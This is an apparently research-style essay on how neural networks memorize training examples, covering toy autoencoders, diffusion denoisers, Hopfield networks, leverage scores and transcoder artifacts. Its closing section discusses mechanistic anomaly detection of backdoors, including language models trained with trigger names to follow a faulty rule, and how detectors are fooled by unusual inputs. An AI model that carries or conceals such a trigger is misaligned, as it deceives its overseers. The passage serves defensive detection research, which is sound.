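A large hidden layer can store many orthogonal examples with a small r². Among a million random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.22, which gives an r² of about 1.3. The examples themselves must still be orthogonal, so a million of them would need inputs with at least a million features.

More dimensions also ease the restriction on shared features. Suppose a model has separate weights for compression and decompression, and its training examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The compression weights can then place each example at any chosen point. Give example i its own number tᵢ and place it at (tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢᵐ). For any q examples, with q at most m/2, the expression

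−(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² … (t − t_q)²

is zero at those q examples and negative at all the rest. It is also a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates plus a constant, which is just what one output computes before its ReLU. Multiplying it by a large enough number and adding a small correction gives a feature its correct strength in each of the q examples and zero in every other.

With unlimited precision, such a model can therefore store its training set exactly if no feature appears in more than m/2 examples. At T = 1,000 in the original design, the most common feature usually appears in six or seven examples, so 14 hidden dimensions would normally be enough. The necessary weights could be enormous, and this argument doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

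Separate weights would also let the model store examples of unequal length, but in principle shared weights can too. Scaling each orthogonal example's direction in A by 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the example's length, keeps all the hidden vectors on one circle. A suitable bias then reproduces each example exactly, provided the circle is large enough for the longest one. An example of half the usual length needs a direction twice as long, so equal lengths make storage easier but aren't necessary.

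Using separate input and output weights does not remove the need for large biases. The earlier argument about neighbouring corners did not assume that the two sets of weights matched, so any regular polygon centred on the origin needs biases of at least the same size. Other kinds of network can also have unlimited capacity in theory. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a hand-built network that memorizes an arbitrary number of first-name and last-name pairs with two neurons. Its mechanism came from neurons in a trained network that did not rely on superposition, so storing many items in a few neurons is not by itself evidence of superposition.

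## Denoising networks, image generators and associative memories

The toy autoencoder only has to copy its input, whereas a denoising autoencoder receives an input with random noise added and has to output the clean version. Diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator, start from pure noise and apply such a network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until an image remains. These models sometimes reproduce training images, and theorems about a small denoising network describe how its weights could store them.

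### The ideal denoiser memorizes

For a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss has a known formula. Given a noisy image y, it outputs a weighted average of the training images:

f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so a generator that followed this formula exactly would only reproduce its training set. Real generators mostly produce new images, which means their networks depart from the formula in some useful way.

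Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, examine when a network memorizes and when it generalizes. Their network has one hidden layer of p units:

h = ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

f(x) = W₂h

Each column of W₁ is the pattern that one hidden unit responds to, and the matching column of W₂ is what that unit adds to the output. Unlike the toy model, this network has its ReLU in the hidden layer, has no biases, and can have more hidden units than training examples.

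### When weight columns become training examples

The main theorem assumes that the training data fall into well-separated clusters. Every example must lie close to its cluster's mean, at a distance of at most α times the mean's length. The cosine of the angle between any two cluster means must be at most β, where β is negative, so all the means are more than 90 degrees apart. Under these conditions the training loss has a local minimizer (a setting of the weights that no small change improves) in which each hidden unit belongs to one cluster. This description is exact apart from an error that shrinks rapidly as the noise decreases relative to the gap between clusters.

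Memorization is the case where every example is its own cluster. If the network has at least as many hidden units as examples, and weight decay is weak enough, there is a local minimizer with one column rᵢxᵢ for each example and zeros in any remaining columns. Without weight decay, rᵢ² = 1/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²).

Suppose the examples have length 1 and σ is 0.2. When example i is the input, without noise, the other units get negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only unit i is active, and the output is 0.96xᵢ. Noise can reach the output only along the direction of xᵢ, so the total squared error is about 0.038 however many pixels the image has. A network that returned its noisy input unchanged would have a squared error of 0.04 per pixel.

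The negative β keeps the other units inactive. If two examples were exactly orthogonal, noise would switch on the wrong unit half the time. But requiring a negative β is a severe condition, because a space with d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 directions that are all more than 90 degrees apart. Among 1,000 such directions, some pair must have a cosine of about −0.001 or higher, which leaves almost no gap below zero. The toy model's inputs can't meet the condition because they have no negative entries.

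The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches this solution. Other minimizers exist, such as ones that split an example between two units. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three common optimizers all reached the solution with one example per column.

### Clusters and duplicates

When there are far fewer hidden units than examples and each cluster has many examples, a local minimizer captures the statistics of the clusters instead. The units assigned to a cluster cover the main directions in which its members vary, and together they approximate the best denoiser for that cluster. The part of the test loss that comes from the finite sample is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the cluster. Capturing cluster statistics is the counterpart of storing features, although a cluster's main directions summarize its variation and need not match the separate properties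 that generated the data.

Large image collections contain duplicates, and a set of identical images is a cluster with no variation. For such data the theorem gives a hybrid solution, in which some columns hold the duplicated images and the others hold the statistics of well-sampled clusters. Jermyn's toy models learned the same kind of solution when he repeated a few examples.

The theorem does not determine how many units each cluster gets, but comparing the losses of different solutions suggests an answer. At low noise and without weight decay, a unit that stores an image with R copies removes about R‖x‖² from the total squared error. A unit that covers one direction in a cluster of N images removes about Nv, where v is the average squared extent of the images along that direction. Storing the duplicate is better when

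R > Nv/‖x‖²

In the toy model, each feature accounts for 1/n of the squared length of the data, so with N = T the condition becomes R > T/n, the rule that Jermyn derived for repeated examples. The two networks are quite different, so the rule seems to depend mainly on the squared error and the limited number of slots.

### One unit for each example

The memorizing solution is a lookup table with one neuron for each stored item, a design that Henighan and colleagues first considered and found wasteful. In the toy model, dozens of examples share two hidden dimensions, whereas here T examples take up T hidden units. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training can write individual examples into the weights, but not the claim that networks store them in superposition.

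This network could not store examples exactly in superposition even if training favoured doing so. It lacks the output ReLU that the toy model's polygons depend on, so it can't reproduce more than p linearly independent examples.

### From five faces to Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues trained the small network on photographs of faces. With 5 training images, the columns of W₁ were recognizable copies of those images. With 10,000, the columns captured general statistics of faces. The network trained on 5 images generated duplicates of them, while the one trained on 10,000 generated new images. When given an unseen face to clean up, the memorizing network produced a clear image of the wrong face, similar to one in its training set.

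The researchers had chosen the 5 images because they were well separated. When they used overlapping images, the network learned roughly an orthonormal basis for the training set. All the images can be rebuilt from this basis, but no column has to match any one of them. Real photographs overlap a great deal, so storing one image per column is a special case even in this small network. The network trained on 10,000 faces generalized although its data did not satisfy the separation condition.

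They then looked for the same contrast in three pretrained generators: EDM, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10; a diffusion transformer (DiT), trained on part of ImageNet; and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. If a unit stores an image, that image should produce one very large activation and little else. In all three, memorized images produced activity concentrated in a few units, while new images produced activity spread more evenly across units.

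This gives a simple detector, which adds a little noise to a generated image, runs it through the network without a text prompt, and measures the standard deviation of the activations in one layer. A high value suggests memorization. The table compares the detector with an earlier method that also needs no prompt. It gives the share of memorized images that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the new ones. AUROC is the probability that a random memorized image scores higher than a random new one.

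| Generator | Images tested | AUROC | Caught | Caught by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,000 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| DiT | 1,000 | 0.995 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM | 200 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, the best method that uses the prompt caught the same 96.1 percent but took twice as long.

These tests are easier than real use. Half the images in each test were memorized, and the DiT and EDM tests left out images of intermediate similarity to the training set. If one generated image in 1,000 were memorized, a detector with the error rates for Stable Diffusion would raise about ten false alarms for every memorized image it caught.

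Steering produced a similar contrast between new and memorized images. The researchers averaged the activations of 100 images in a target style and added a multiple of this average while Stable Diffusion generated another image. As the multiple increased, new images took on the style gradually, while memorized ones barely changed at first and then changed abruptly. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, with no numerical score.

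Spiky activations could have causes other than storage, so it is more convincing to test how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the theorem's network, only one unit is active near a stored example, and every output there is a multiple of that example. Near memorized images, the output of Stable Diffusion and EDM also varied almost entirely in the direction of the memorized image.

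None of this shows whether the units that fire for one memorized image also fire for others. A dedicated unit would produce concentrated activity, but so would a sparse code in superposition, in which each image has its own small combination of shared units. Telling the two apart would require comparing the active units across many memorized images.

### Feeding the output back in

Researchers found another possible sign of storage in ordinary autoencoders before the toy model existed. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, point out that fitting the training data exactly is weaker than memorizing it, since a function can pass through every training point without giving any way to find those points again. They recovered training images by repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as its input. This works if the training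 image is an attractor, meaning that the process returns to it from any sufficiently close starting point. All eigenvalues of the network's derivative at the image must be smaller than 1 in absolute value, so that small errors shrink over repeated passes.

They trained one network, ten layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on 500 small ImageNet photographs until its loss was below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs became attractors. The network often recovered the right photograph even when half of it was corrupted, and none of 60,000 other starting images led to an attractor outside the training set, though other networks did have extra attractors. An earlier paper, *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), describes networks that send almost any image to a training example in a single pass. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020)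 shows theoretically that very wide networks can hold several examples as attractors if the input vectors are long enough.

The 500-image network was wider than its training set, so it too could store its examples without superposition. Examples stored in superposition may not be attractors at all. In the exact polygon with 30 examples, a stored example presented at 99 percent strength comes out at 54 percent, and a second pass through the model gives zero. Small errors in strength grow like this in any exact polygon with more than four corners, so a search for attractors would miss examples stored this way.

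Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, did find attractors in autoencoders with a narrow middle layer. They trained 30 networks on three image collections, with middle layers of 2 to 512 numbers. In the narrowest networks, with up to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images and the test error was high. Wider networks had lower test error, and their attractors were less like any particular image. The researchers attribute the narrow networks' results to too much regularization rather than overfitting, because a narrow layer forces the network to squeeze different inputs together.

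This is only weak evidence for a connection with the toy model's very tight bottleneck. The measure compares each attractor with the most similar training image, and a blurred average of many handwritten digits would also look a lot like some of them.

### Hopfield networks and their capacity

Physicists had studied stored examples as stable states long before this, in Hopfield networks. These are the classic associative memories, systems that recover a complete pattern from a damaged one. A Hopfield network has N units, each at +1 or −1, with a connection between every pair. To store T patterns, it sets the connection between units i and j to

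Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where ξ is a pattern and the sum runs over all T of them. Each unit then repeatedly takes the sign of its total input from the others. If the network starts in a stored pattern, the input to each unit is the pattern's own value plus interference from the other patterns, with a typical size of √(T/N). While the interference is small, the signs stay correct and the pattern is stable.

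A network of N units can store about 0.138N random patterns, so one with 1,000 units can hold about 138. Beyond that limit, recall fails for all the patterns together. The network also has stable states that were never stored, called spurious states. Some are blends of stored patterns, such as the majority vote of three patterns, which agrees with each of them in three-quarters of the positions.

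*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) explains how newer versions of the Hopfield network raise its capacity. A Hopfield network lowers an energy in which each pattern contributes the square of its overlap with the current state. Replacing the square with a steeper function makes the best-matching pattern stand out more. In a network of N units, the capacity grows as N² with a cube and as 2^(N/2) with an exponential. For 100 units, allowing 1 percent errors, the formulas give about 15 patterns for the square and about 500 for the cube. The exponential version could hold something like 10¹⁵.

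Like the toy polygons, these networks can hold more items than they have dimensions. But the exponential version's description grows with every pattern it stores, because its energy has a separate term for each one. The original Hopfield network combines all its patterns in one fixed grid of connections, but it holds fewer patterns than it has units.

### From stored patterns to shared features

Random patterns have nothing in common for a network to discover. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) instead builds each pattern as the sign of a random weighted sum of shared features. The network goes through three phases as the number of patterns grows. At first, the patterns are stable. With more patterns, the stable states resemble neither patterns nor features. With more still, the features become stable, although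 the network was given only the patterns. Adding up enough patterns averages out what is particular to each, so the connections approach those of a network that stores the features.

This is the closest parallel to the three regimes that Henighan and colleagues described: examples, a messy middle and features. But the toy model's messy middle was largely the result of poor training, and better-trained models stored clusters of examples there. Poor training can't explain the Hopfield network's disordered phase, because a formula sets the network's connections. The networks also differ when there are too many features. With more than about 0.138 features per unit, none of them ever becomes stable in the Hopfield network, whereas the toy model learns only five of its 10,000 features.

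Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) studied the same model further in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*. In simulations with 32,000 units, training patterns were stable when there were few of them, became unstable as their number grew, and became stable again once the network had learned the features. New patterns made from the same features were then stable too. Each pattern is a blend of features, so the blended states that spoil recall in an ordinary Hopfield network represent valid data here.

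A training example can therefore be stable either because the network stored it or because the network can assemble it from features. We can tell these two cases apart only by testing the network on unseen examples.

### Blended images in diffusion models

The ideal denoiser for a finite training set follows the same energy function as a modern associative memory. The training images are the stored patterns, and the noise level controls how sharply the energy separates them. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) used this connection to look for spurious states in diffusion models. In a small demonstration with points on a circle, a model trained on 2 points reproduced them, one trained on 9 also settled on points outside its training set, and one trained on 1,000 covered the circle.

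They then trained models on four image collections, using 38 training-set sizes for each, and classified the generated images by their near-duplicates. An image counted as memorized if it matched a training image, spurious if it matched only other generated images, and new if it matched neither. As the training set grew, the memorized share fell and the new share rose, with a small peak of spurious images in between. One model kept generating the same one-sleeved shirt, though the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

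An intermediate regime also appears in realistic image models, but the theory does not fully explain it. With two training images, the ideal energy has a single low point halfway between them as long as the noise exceeds half the distance between them. At lower noise, this point splits into two, one near each image. Generation ends at very low noise, so an ideal denoiser would produce only the training images. Any spurious image that survives to the end must therefore come from the network's failure to match the ideal denoiser. Zhang and colleagues make the related criticism that the memory account can understate the trained network's role.

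Pham and colleagues do not claim that the spurious images are mixtures of training images, so it is unclear how closely these images resemble the clusters in the toy model. Their evidence from Stable Diffusion is a few selected images. A later account of the work, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), also states that it does not prove that spurious states cause generalization.

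### Double descent with repeated noise

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (September 2026) attributes much of the conflict over double descent in diffusion models to how many noisy versions of each image the model sees. For a model that is a weighted sum of p fixed random functions, trained on T images with k noisy versions of each, the test loss peaks at p = kT, where the model can just fit every noisy version. But the loss starts to rise much earlier, at about p = T, whatever the value of k.

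| Noisy versions per image | Where the peak is | Test loss in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| One | p = T | Falls below its earlier minimum |
| Several | p = kT | Falls, but stays above its earlier minimum |
| Unlimited | No peak | Rises after its minimum and stays high |

With one noisy version per image, training is ordinary regression, and the familiar second descent appears. In practice k, the number of noisy versions per image, is roughly the number of passes through the training set, which is around 2,000 in two well-known set-ups. The loss then peaks at model sizes thousands of times larger than those where it begins to rise, so practitioners would normally see only the rise.

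The researchers checked this by training U-Nets, a common network for image generation, on up to 8,192 small grey photographs of faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. The test loss peaked roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of pixel values to fit. With 2,048 images and 8 noisy versions of each, there are about 17 million pixel values. With 2,000 versions of each, there would be about 4 billion. The researchers don't expect the peak to follow this simple count in networks in general.

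Past the peak, variance falls as it does in regression, but the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many training sets, keeps growing. This is because training pushes the network toward the ideal denoiser for the training images, which memorizes them. Adding parameters brings the network closer to that denoiser and so increases the bias.

In these models the second descent leads towards memorization, while in the toy model it ends with features. Much of the difference comes from which quantity varies. If the model size stays fixed and the training set grows, the same formulas predict memorization first, then a peak in test loss at T = p/k, then a fall until T is about p, which is the order in the toy model. In the formulas, generalization is best at k times the number of examples where exact fitting ends. The corrected toy results have a similar gap, with exact storage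 ending at about 1,000 examples and features becoming the best solution at 500,000. The causes may differ, since the toy model is not trained on noisy copies.

Direct counts of copied images in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) show that larger networks copied more of their training data, and that more examples or suitable weight decay reduced the copying. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) tests U-Nets that generate a face from a noisy version of it. With a network of width 16 and a slightly noisy input, 99 percent of outputs were memorized after training on 8,192 images and 52 percent after training on 32,768. Copying also depends on how much the input reveals. When the input was very noisy, the figures fell to 18 percent and zero.

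Regularization removes the peak in test loss here too. With the best weight penalty, or with training stopped at the right moment, test loss fell steadily as models grew, and large regularized models did better than unregularized ones of any size. A separate image-quality score still showed double descent in the models whose training was stopped early. The U-Net tests cover only one face dataset and networks much smaller than the leading image generators.

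## Detecting stored examples in trained networks

Data dimensionality can be computed without a list of a network's true features, so Olah could use a variant of it to look for stored images in a small digit classifier. He described the test in a comment accompanying the paper by Henighan and colleagues. Hobbhahn then tested Olah's measure under many conditions, and one result casts serious doubt on it.

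### Olah's test on handwritten digits

The network had one hidden layer of 512 units. It had learned to name the digit in each image of MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Plain data dimensionality scores an example along its own hidden vector, and Olah expected this to work badly in a real network. Even a memorized image of a 7 probably activates some features that it shares with other 7s. So he scored each image along whichever direction v singles it out best:

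Dᵢ* = sup_v (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Here hⱼ is the hidden vector of image j, and the sum runs over all the training images, including i. The supremum, sup, is the highest value that any choice of v can reach. Olah called this score the maximal data dimensionality. If the 7 also produces some activity that no other image produces, a v along that activity gives the 7 a score close to 1, however much of its other activity it shares with other images.

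Most images had roughly the same score, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical value and tended to belong to strange-looking images. Olah thought the network might have memorized these images and "special cased" them, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

### The score is the leverage of statistics

The supremum has an exact formula. Olah's comment doesn't give one, so what follows is an independent derivation from standard facts.

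Let H be the grid whose columns are the hidden vectors, and let M = HHᵀ. The denominator of the score is then vᵀMv. Suppose first that M is invertible, and write u = M^(1/2)v. The score along v becomes

(u · M^(−1/2)hᵢ)² / ‖u‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖M^(−1/2)hᵢ‖², and it reaches that value when v = M⁻¹hᵢ. Therefore

Dᵢ* = hᵢᵀ(HHᵀ)⁺hᵢ

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when M isn't invertible, for instance because some units never fire. All hidden vectors are zero along the directions the pseudoinverse leaves out, so those directions can't affect the score.

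Statisticians call this quantity the leverage score. In regression, an observation with high leverage has inputs so unusual that the fit has to pass close to it. *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) lists the ratio that Olah maximized as a well-known property of leverage.

Leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the rank of H, as Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2014) explain in *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation*. If all 512 units are live and none is a linear combination of the others, the average score on MNIST is 512/60,000, or about 0.0085, and the maximum is only about 117 times that. If the typical score is near the average, Olah's outliers are close to the maximum, and each has a direction almost to itself.

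The formula also makes the score much easier to compute, because it replaces a search with a single inversion of a 512 × 512 matrix. Hobbhahn used gradient descent to search for the best v for every image, and he warned that an unfinished search produces a curve that looks interpretable but is wrong. Olah advised checking that the scores add up to the number of live units, which is another form of the rank property.

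### What a high score can and cannot pick out

Duplicates of an image lower its score. If R copies of an image share a direction that no other image uses, each copy scores 1/R. With 117 copies, each would score no more than the average image. A search for high scores would therefore miss heavily repeated examples, even though storing them would reduce the training loss most.

Superposition also lowers an example's score. Because the scores add up to the rank, at most 512 images can score 1. In the toy model's polygon of 30 examples, every example scores 2/30, which is the average, so none stands out even though the model has stored them all. The effect is milder if a network stores only some of its examples this way. If 1,000 images shared 100 directions that no other image used, they would average 0.1, still twelve times the MNIST average. But the highest scores belong to examples with a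 dimension of their own, which examples in superposition don't have.

The formula also contains no labels and no output weights. In linear regression there is an exact expression for what this omits. Suppose the hidden layer is fixed and least squares fits the output. Adding example i to the training set then moves the prediction for i by

Dᵢ* × (yᵢ − prediction for i from the other examples)

where yᵢ is the correct answer. An odd-looking 7 that the other images already lead the network to call a 7 can have a leverage of 0.9, yet adding it changes almost nothing. In this setting, the score measures how much room there is to memorize an example. Whether the fit uses that room depends on the second factor.

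### Hobbhahn's tests

Hobbhahn repeated the experiment on 50,000 MNIST images and got a curve of nearly the same shape. He interpreted the images with the highest scores as memorized, but the really weird ones were at the very bottom of the range. In *More findings on maximal data dimension* he also varied the network and its training:

| What he varied | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Nearly identical curves; rank correlation above 0.87 between every pair of networks |
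| Number of hidden units | Similar shape, with higher scores in larger networks |
| Number of training images | Flatter curves with more images |
| Weight decay | Almost none |
| Amount of training | Almost none, even compared with the random starting weights |

The rise with the number of hidden units is arithmetic, as Hobbhahn recognized, because the scores have to add up to the number of live units. Arithmetic also explains part of the result of his test on the toy autoencoder. The average score there is m/T whatever the model does, so the curves had to be lower for larger training sets. Hobbhahn predicted high, flat curves for small sets and lower, sloping ones for large sets, and the plots seemed to agree, but only the change from flat to sloping is evidence. He warned that stretching the curves to equal length might have distorted their shape.

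Hobbhahn expected stronger weight decay to reduce memorization and flatten the curve, but he saw a small effect in the opposite direction.

The training images that the network misclassified had scores spread almost evenly over the whole range. He had expected their scores to be low, because he thought a low score marked an image the network had not learned. In networks that he stopped training after 1 to 40 iterations, the misclassified images even had slightly more high scores than low ones. A network that has stored an image together with its label should classify that image correctly, so a high score alone can't mean that the network has stored both. The slight excess of high scores makes more sense if a high score marks unusual activity in the hidden layer, since images that cause such activity probably take longer to learn.

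Olah rescaled every image to length 1, because otherwise digits with many bright pixels are identified as exceptions. When an example's leverage score is small, doubling the length of its hidden vector nearly quadruples the score. An image can therefore score high just because its strokes are thick.

### The same curve before training

The most damaging result is in the last row of the table, for a network with random weights. That network had not been trained on any images, so it can't have stored any, yet its curve looked almost the same as the trained network's, and the two networks' scores put the images in a very similar order. Hobbhahn also measured the scores over the first ten batches of training, and they barely changed. He had no good explanation. A commenter on the post drew the obvious conclusion that we can't learn anything about the trained network from a shape that is already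 present at initialization.

A random hidden layer computes 512 random functions of the image, so an unusual image tends to get unusual values, and therefore high leverage. Training that only rotated or stretched the hidden space would not change these scores, because leverage stays the same when every hidden vector is multiplied by the same invertible matrix. Training can change the scores in other ways because of the ReLU, but the images themselves probably account for most of the curve.

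The agreement between seeds then looks like much weaker evidence of memorization. Networks with different seeds would rank the images similarly if they had all memorized the same ones, but also if they had memorized nothing and some images were odder than others. The commenter suggested comparing seeds to find images that inherently need more room. The correlation of 0.87 is informative for that purpose, but it doesn't show that any network stored those images.

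The commenter's conclusion may be slightly too strong. The output layer can more easily fit an image separately if that image has high leverage at the start of training, so the score could help predict which images a network will memorize. But without a comparison, a high score is not evidence that the network has memorized an image.

### A comparison that could repair it

The simplest comparison is to compute each image's score before and after training and look for images whose score has risen. This removes the part of the score that was already there at initialization. But a score could also rise because the network learned a useful feature that few images have.

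A better test would compare networks that trained on the image with networks that did not. For the second group, one has to add the image's hidden vector to H before computing the score, so that both groups use the same formula. An image that is merely odd should score high in both groups, while a special-cased image should score higher in the networks that trained on it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) made this kind of comparison for accuracy in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorization score works like counterfactual memorization, with performance measured as the probability that a network labels the image correctly. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and another 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Each network was trained on a random 70 percent of the images in its dataset, so each image was in the training data of about 2,800 networks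 and missing from about 1,200.

Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST than on the other data sets. On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the images had scores of at least 0.3. MNIST is therefore a poor data set for finding memorized images, and many of Olah's outliers may be images that a network could classify without having trained on them.

As a shortcut, they also tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorized examples, which they took as evidence that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. A test of D* would also have to retrain the whole network.

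Nobody appears to have run that test, but *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) checks a different single-network score against Feldman and Zhang's results. The score measures how well an image's own class covers its position in the network's output space, compared with how well the whole training set does. A low score suggests a memorized image, and on CIFAR-100 the score had a rank correlation of −0.76 with memorization. Despite this strong correlation across the data set, the score flagged only 88 of the 500 most memorized images, compared with 18 or 19 for simpler measures such as the loss and about 5 expected by chance.

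*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Feldman and Zhang's measure, like counterfactual memorization, misses the memorization of near-copies. D* would be about 0.5 for each of two images that resemble each other but nothing else, so it could complement their measure.

### A datapoint feature that the network doesn't have

Another way to look for stored examples is to train a second, more readable network, such as a transcoder, to imitate part of the first. A transcoder is a wide layer that receives the same input as a layer of the original network and learns to predict that layer's output with only a few units active at a time. Researchers call these units features and study them in place of the original neurons. A feature that fires for one training example looks like direct evidence that the network stored that example.

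Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which this inference is wrong. The original layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two ReLU units per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input is usually zero and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1. On data like this, the transcoder easily finds the same units as the original. Olah then replaced a fixed share of the transcoder's training inputs with one particular point p, which has a 1 in each of its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature:

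y += p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This feature fires on p and outputs p, so it is a datapoint feature. But the original layer processes p like any other input and stores nothing about it, because the definition of absolute value fixed the layer's weights before p entered the data.

This happens only if the point recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training penalizes active features. With the datapoint feature, p needs to activate only one feature, instead of the three it otherwise activates, one for each nonzero input. When Olah varied both the repetition and the penalty, the amount of memorization depended on their product, so more repetition could make up for a weaker penalty.

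At 5 percent repetition, the effect was marginal but clear. The transcoder had a datapoint feature, and the three features for the individual inputs had rotated so that they no longer fired on p. In Jermyn's toy models, a repeated example replaced a feature because there was too little room for both. The transcoder instead kept all its ordinary features and added the datapoint feature, which reduced activity.

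The transcoder can match the original layer on p but not on a scaled copy of p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is exactly right. If p is halved, the activation becomes ReLU(1.5 − 2), which is zero. The three rotated features are also inactive, provided they have no positive bias. The transcoder therefore outputs zero, while the original layer outputs p at half strength. Inputs like this almost never occur in training, so the training error can be low despite this difference.

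### Matching Jacobians

Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer at p, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, so that part of the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs, and with λ = 1 it produces a block of nine ones.

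Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, the tables differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole tables takes a lot of computation for a large network. Instead, one can multiply both tables by the same random vector and compare the results, which takes little computation and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

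With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah asks readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results at a lab meeting and describes two limits of the method.

The transcoder can artificially improve the match between the Jacobians by creating features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes when they fire, but they barely fire, so they add little activity. Olah used a sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features, which helped significantly.

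The other limit, which matters more for stored examples, is that if the original layer uses superposition, its Jacobian contains interference as well as real mechanisms. A feature spread over ten neurons should produce one strong direction in the Jacobian and nine weak ones, which come from the other things those neurons represent. Olah thinks a transcoder should not reproduce these weak directions, so a perfect match is not the goal. But it is unclear how to tell interference from a faint trace of a stored example that shares its neurons with many others.

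### How far to trust the tools

Real transcoders match the Jacobian poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured an alignment of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match, in one layer of a 4-billion-parameter language model. Features that closely match a single neuron accounted for essentially all of that alignment. The other features reached only about 0.05 by themselves and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder with a different seed. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) reports that the match seems to get worse as transcoders grow, and proposes a different kind of replacement layer that matches better.

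Retraining from a new seed is a useful check, but it would probably not expose Olah's datapoint feature. That feature comes from repetition in the data, so a second transcoder trained on the same data would probably learn it too.

Random baselines reveal a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity without modelling its computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Without the random comparisons, these scores, like Hobbhahn's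 curves, would have looked like evidence of learning.

Transcoders may still be a better tool than sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in an artificial test with known features. The directions that transcoders found had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. So a transcoder's features can be real, but a datapoint feature may be an artifact of the transcoder rather than part of the network. One way to check is to test the original layer directly, which in Olah's example only requires halving the input.

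### Flagging special cases as anomalies

Olah also saw D* as an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a network produces its output through an unusual internal process, without requiring anyone to understand that process. Special-casing a training image would be one such process. Another is a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, which someone has trained into the network. Hobbhahn gave detecting backdoors as one of his reasons for studying memorization.

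D* is closely related to a standard anomaly detector, except that the usual detector measures distance from the average activation and D* measures it from the origin. D* times the number of training images equals the squared Mahalanobis distance of a hidden vector from the origin, which is distance measured relative to how much the data vary in each direction. This makes precise Olah's remark that D* is closely related to the log-likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to the activations.

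Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this detector and many others. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy prompts with names from the first group. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

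They also encountered the same confusion as with D*. In the original task, all normal prompts used the name "Alice" and all anomalous ones used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When they used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task but one. An unusual activation may reflect an unusual input that the network handles in the normal way.

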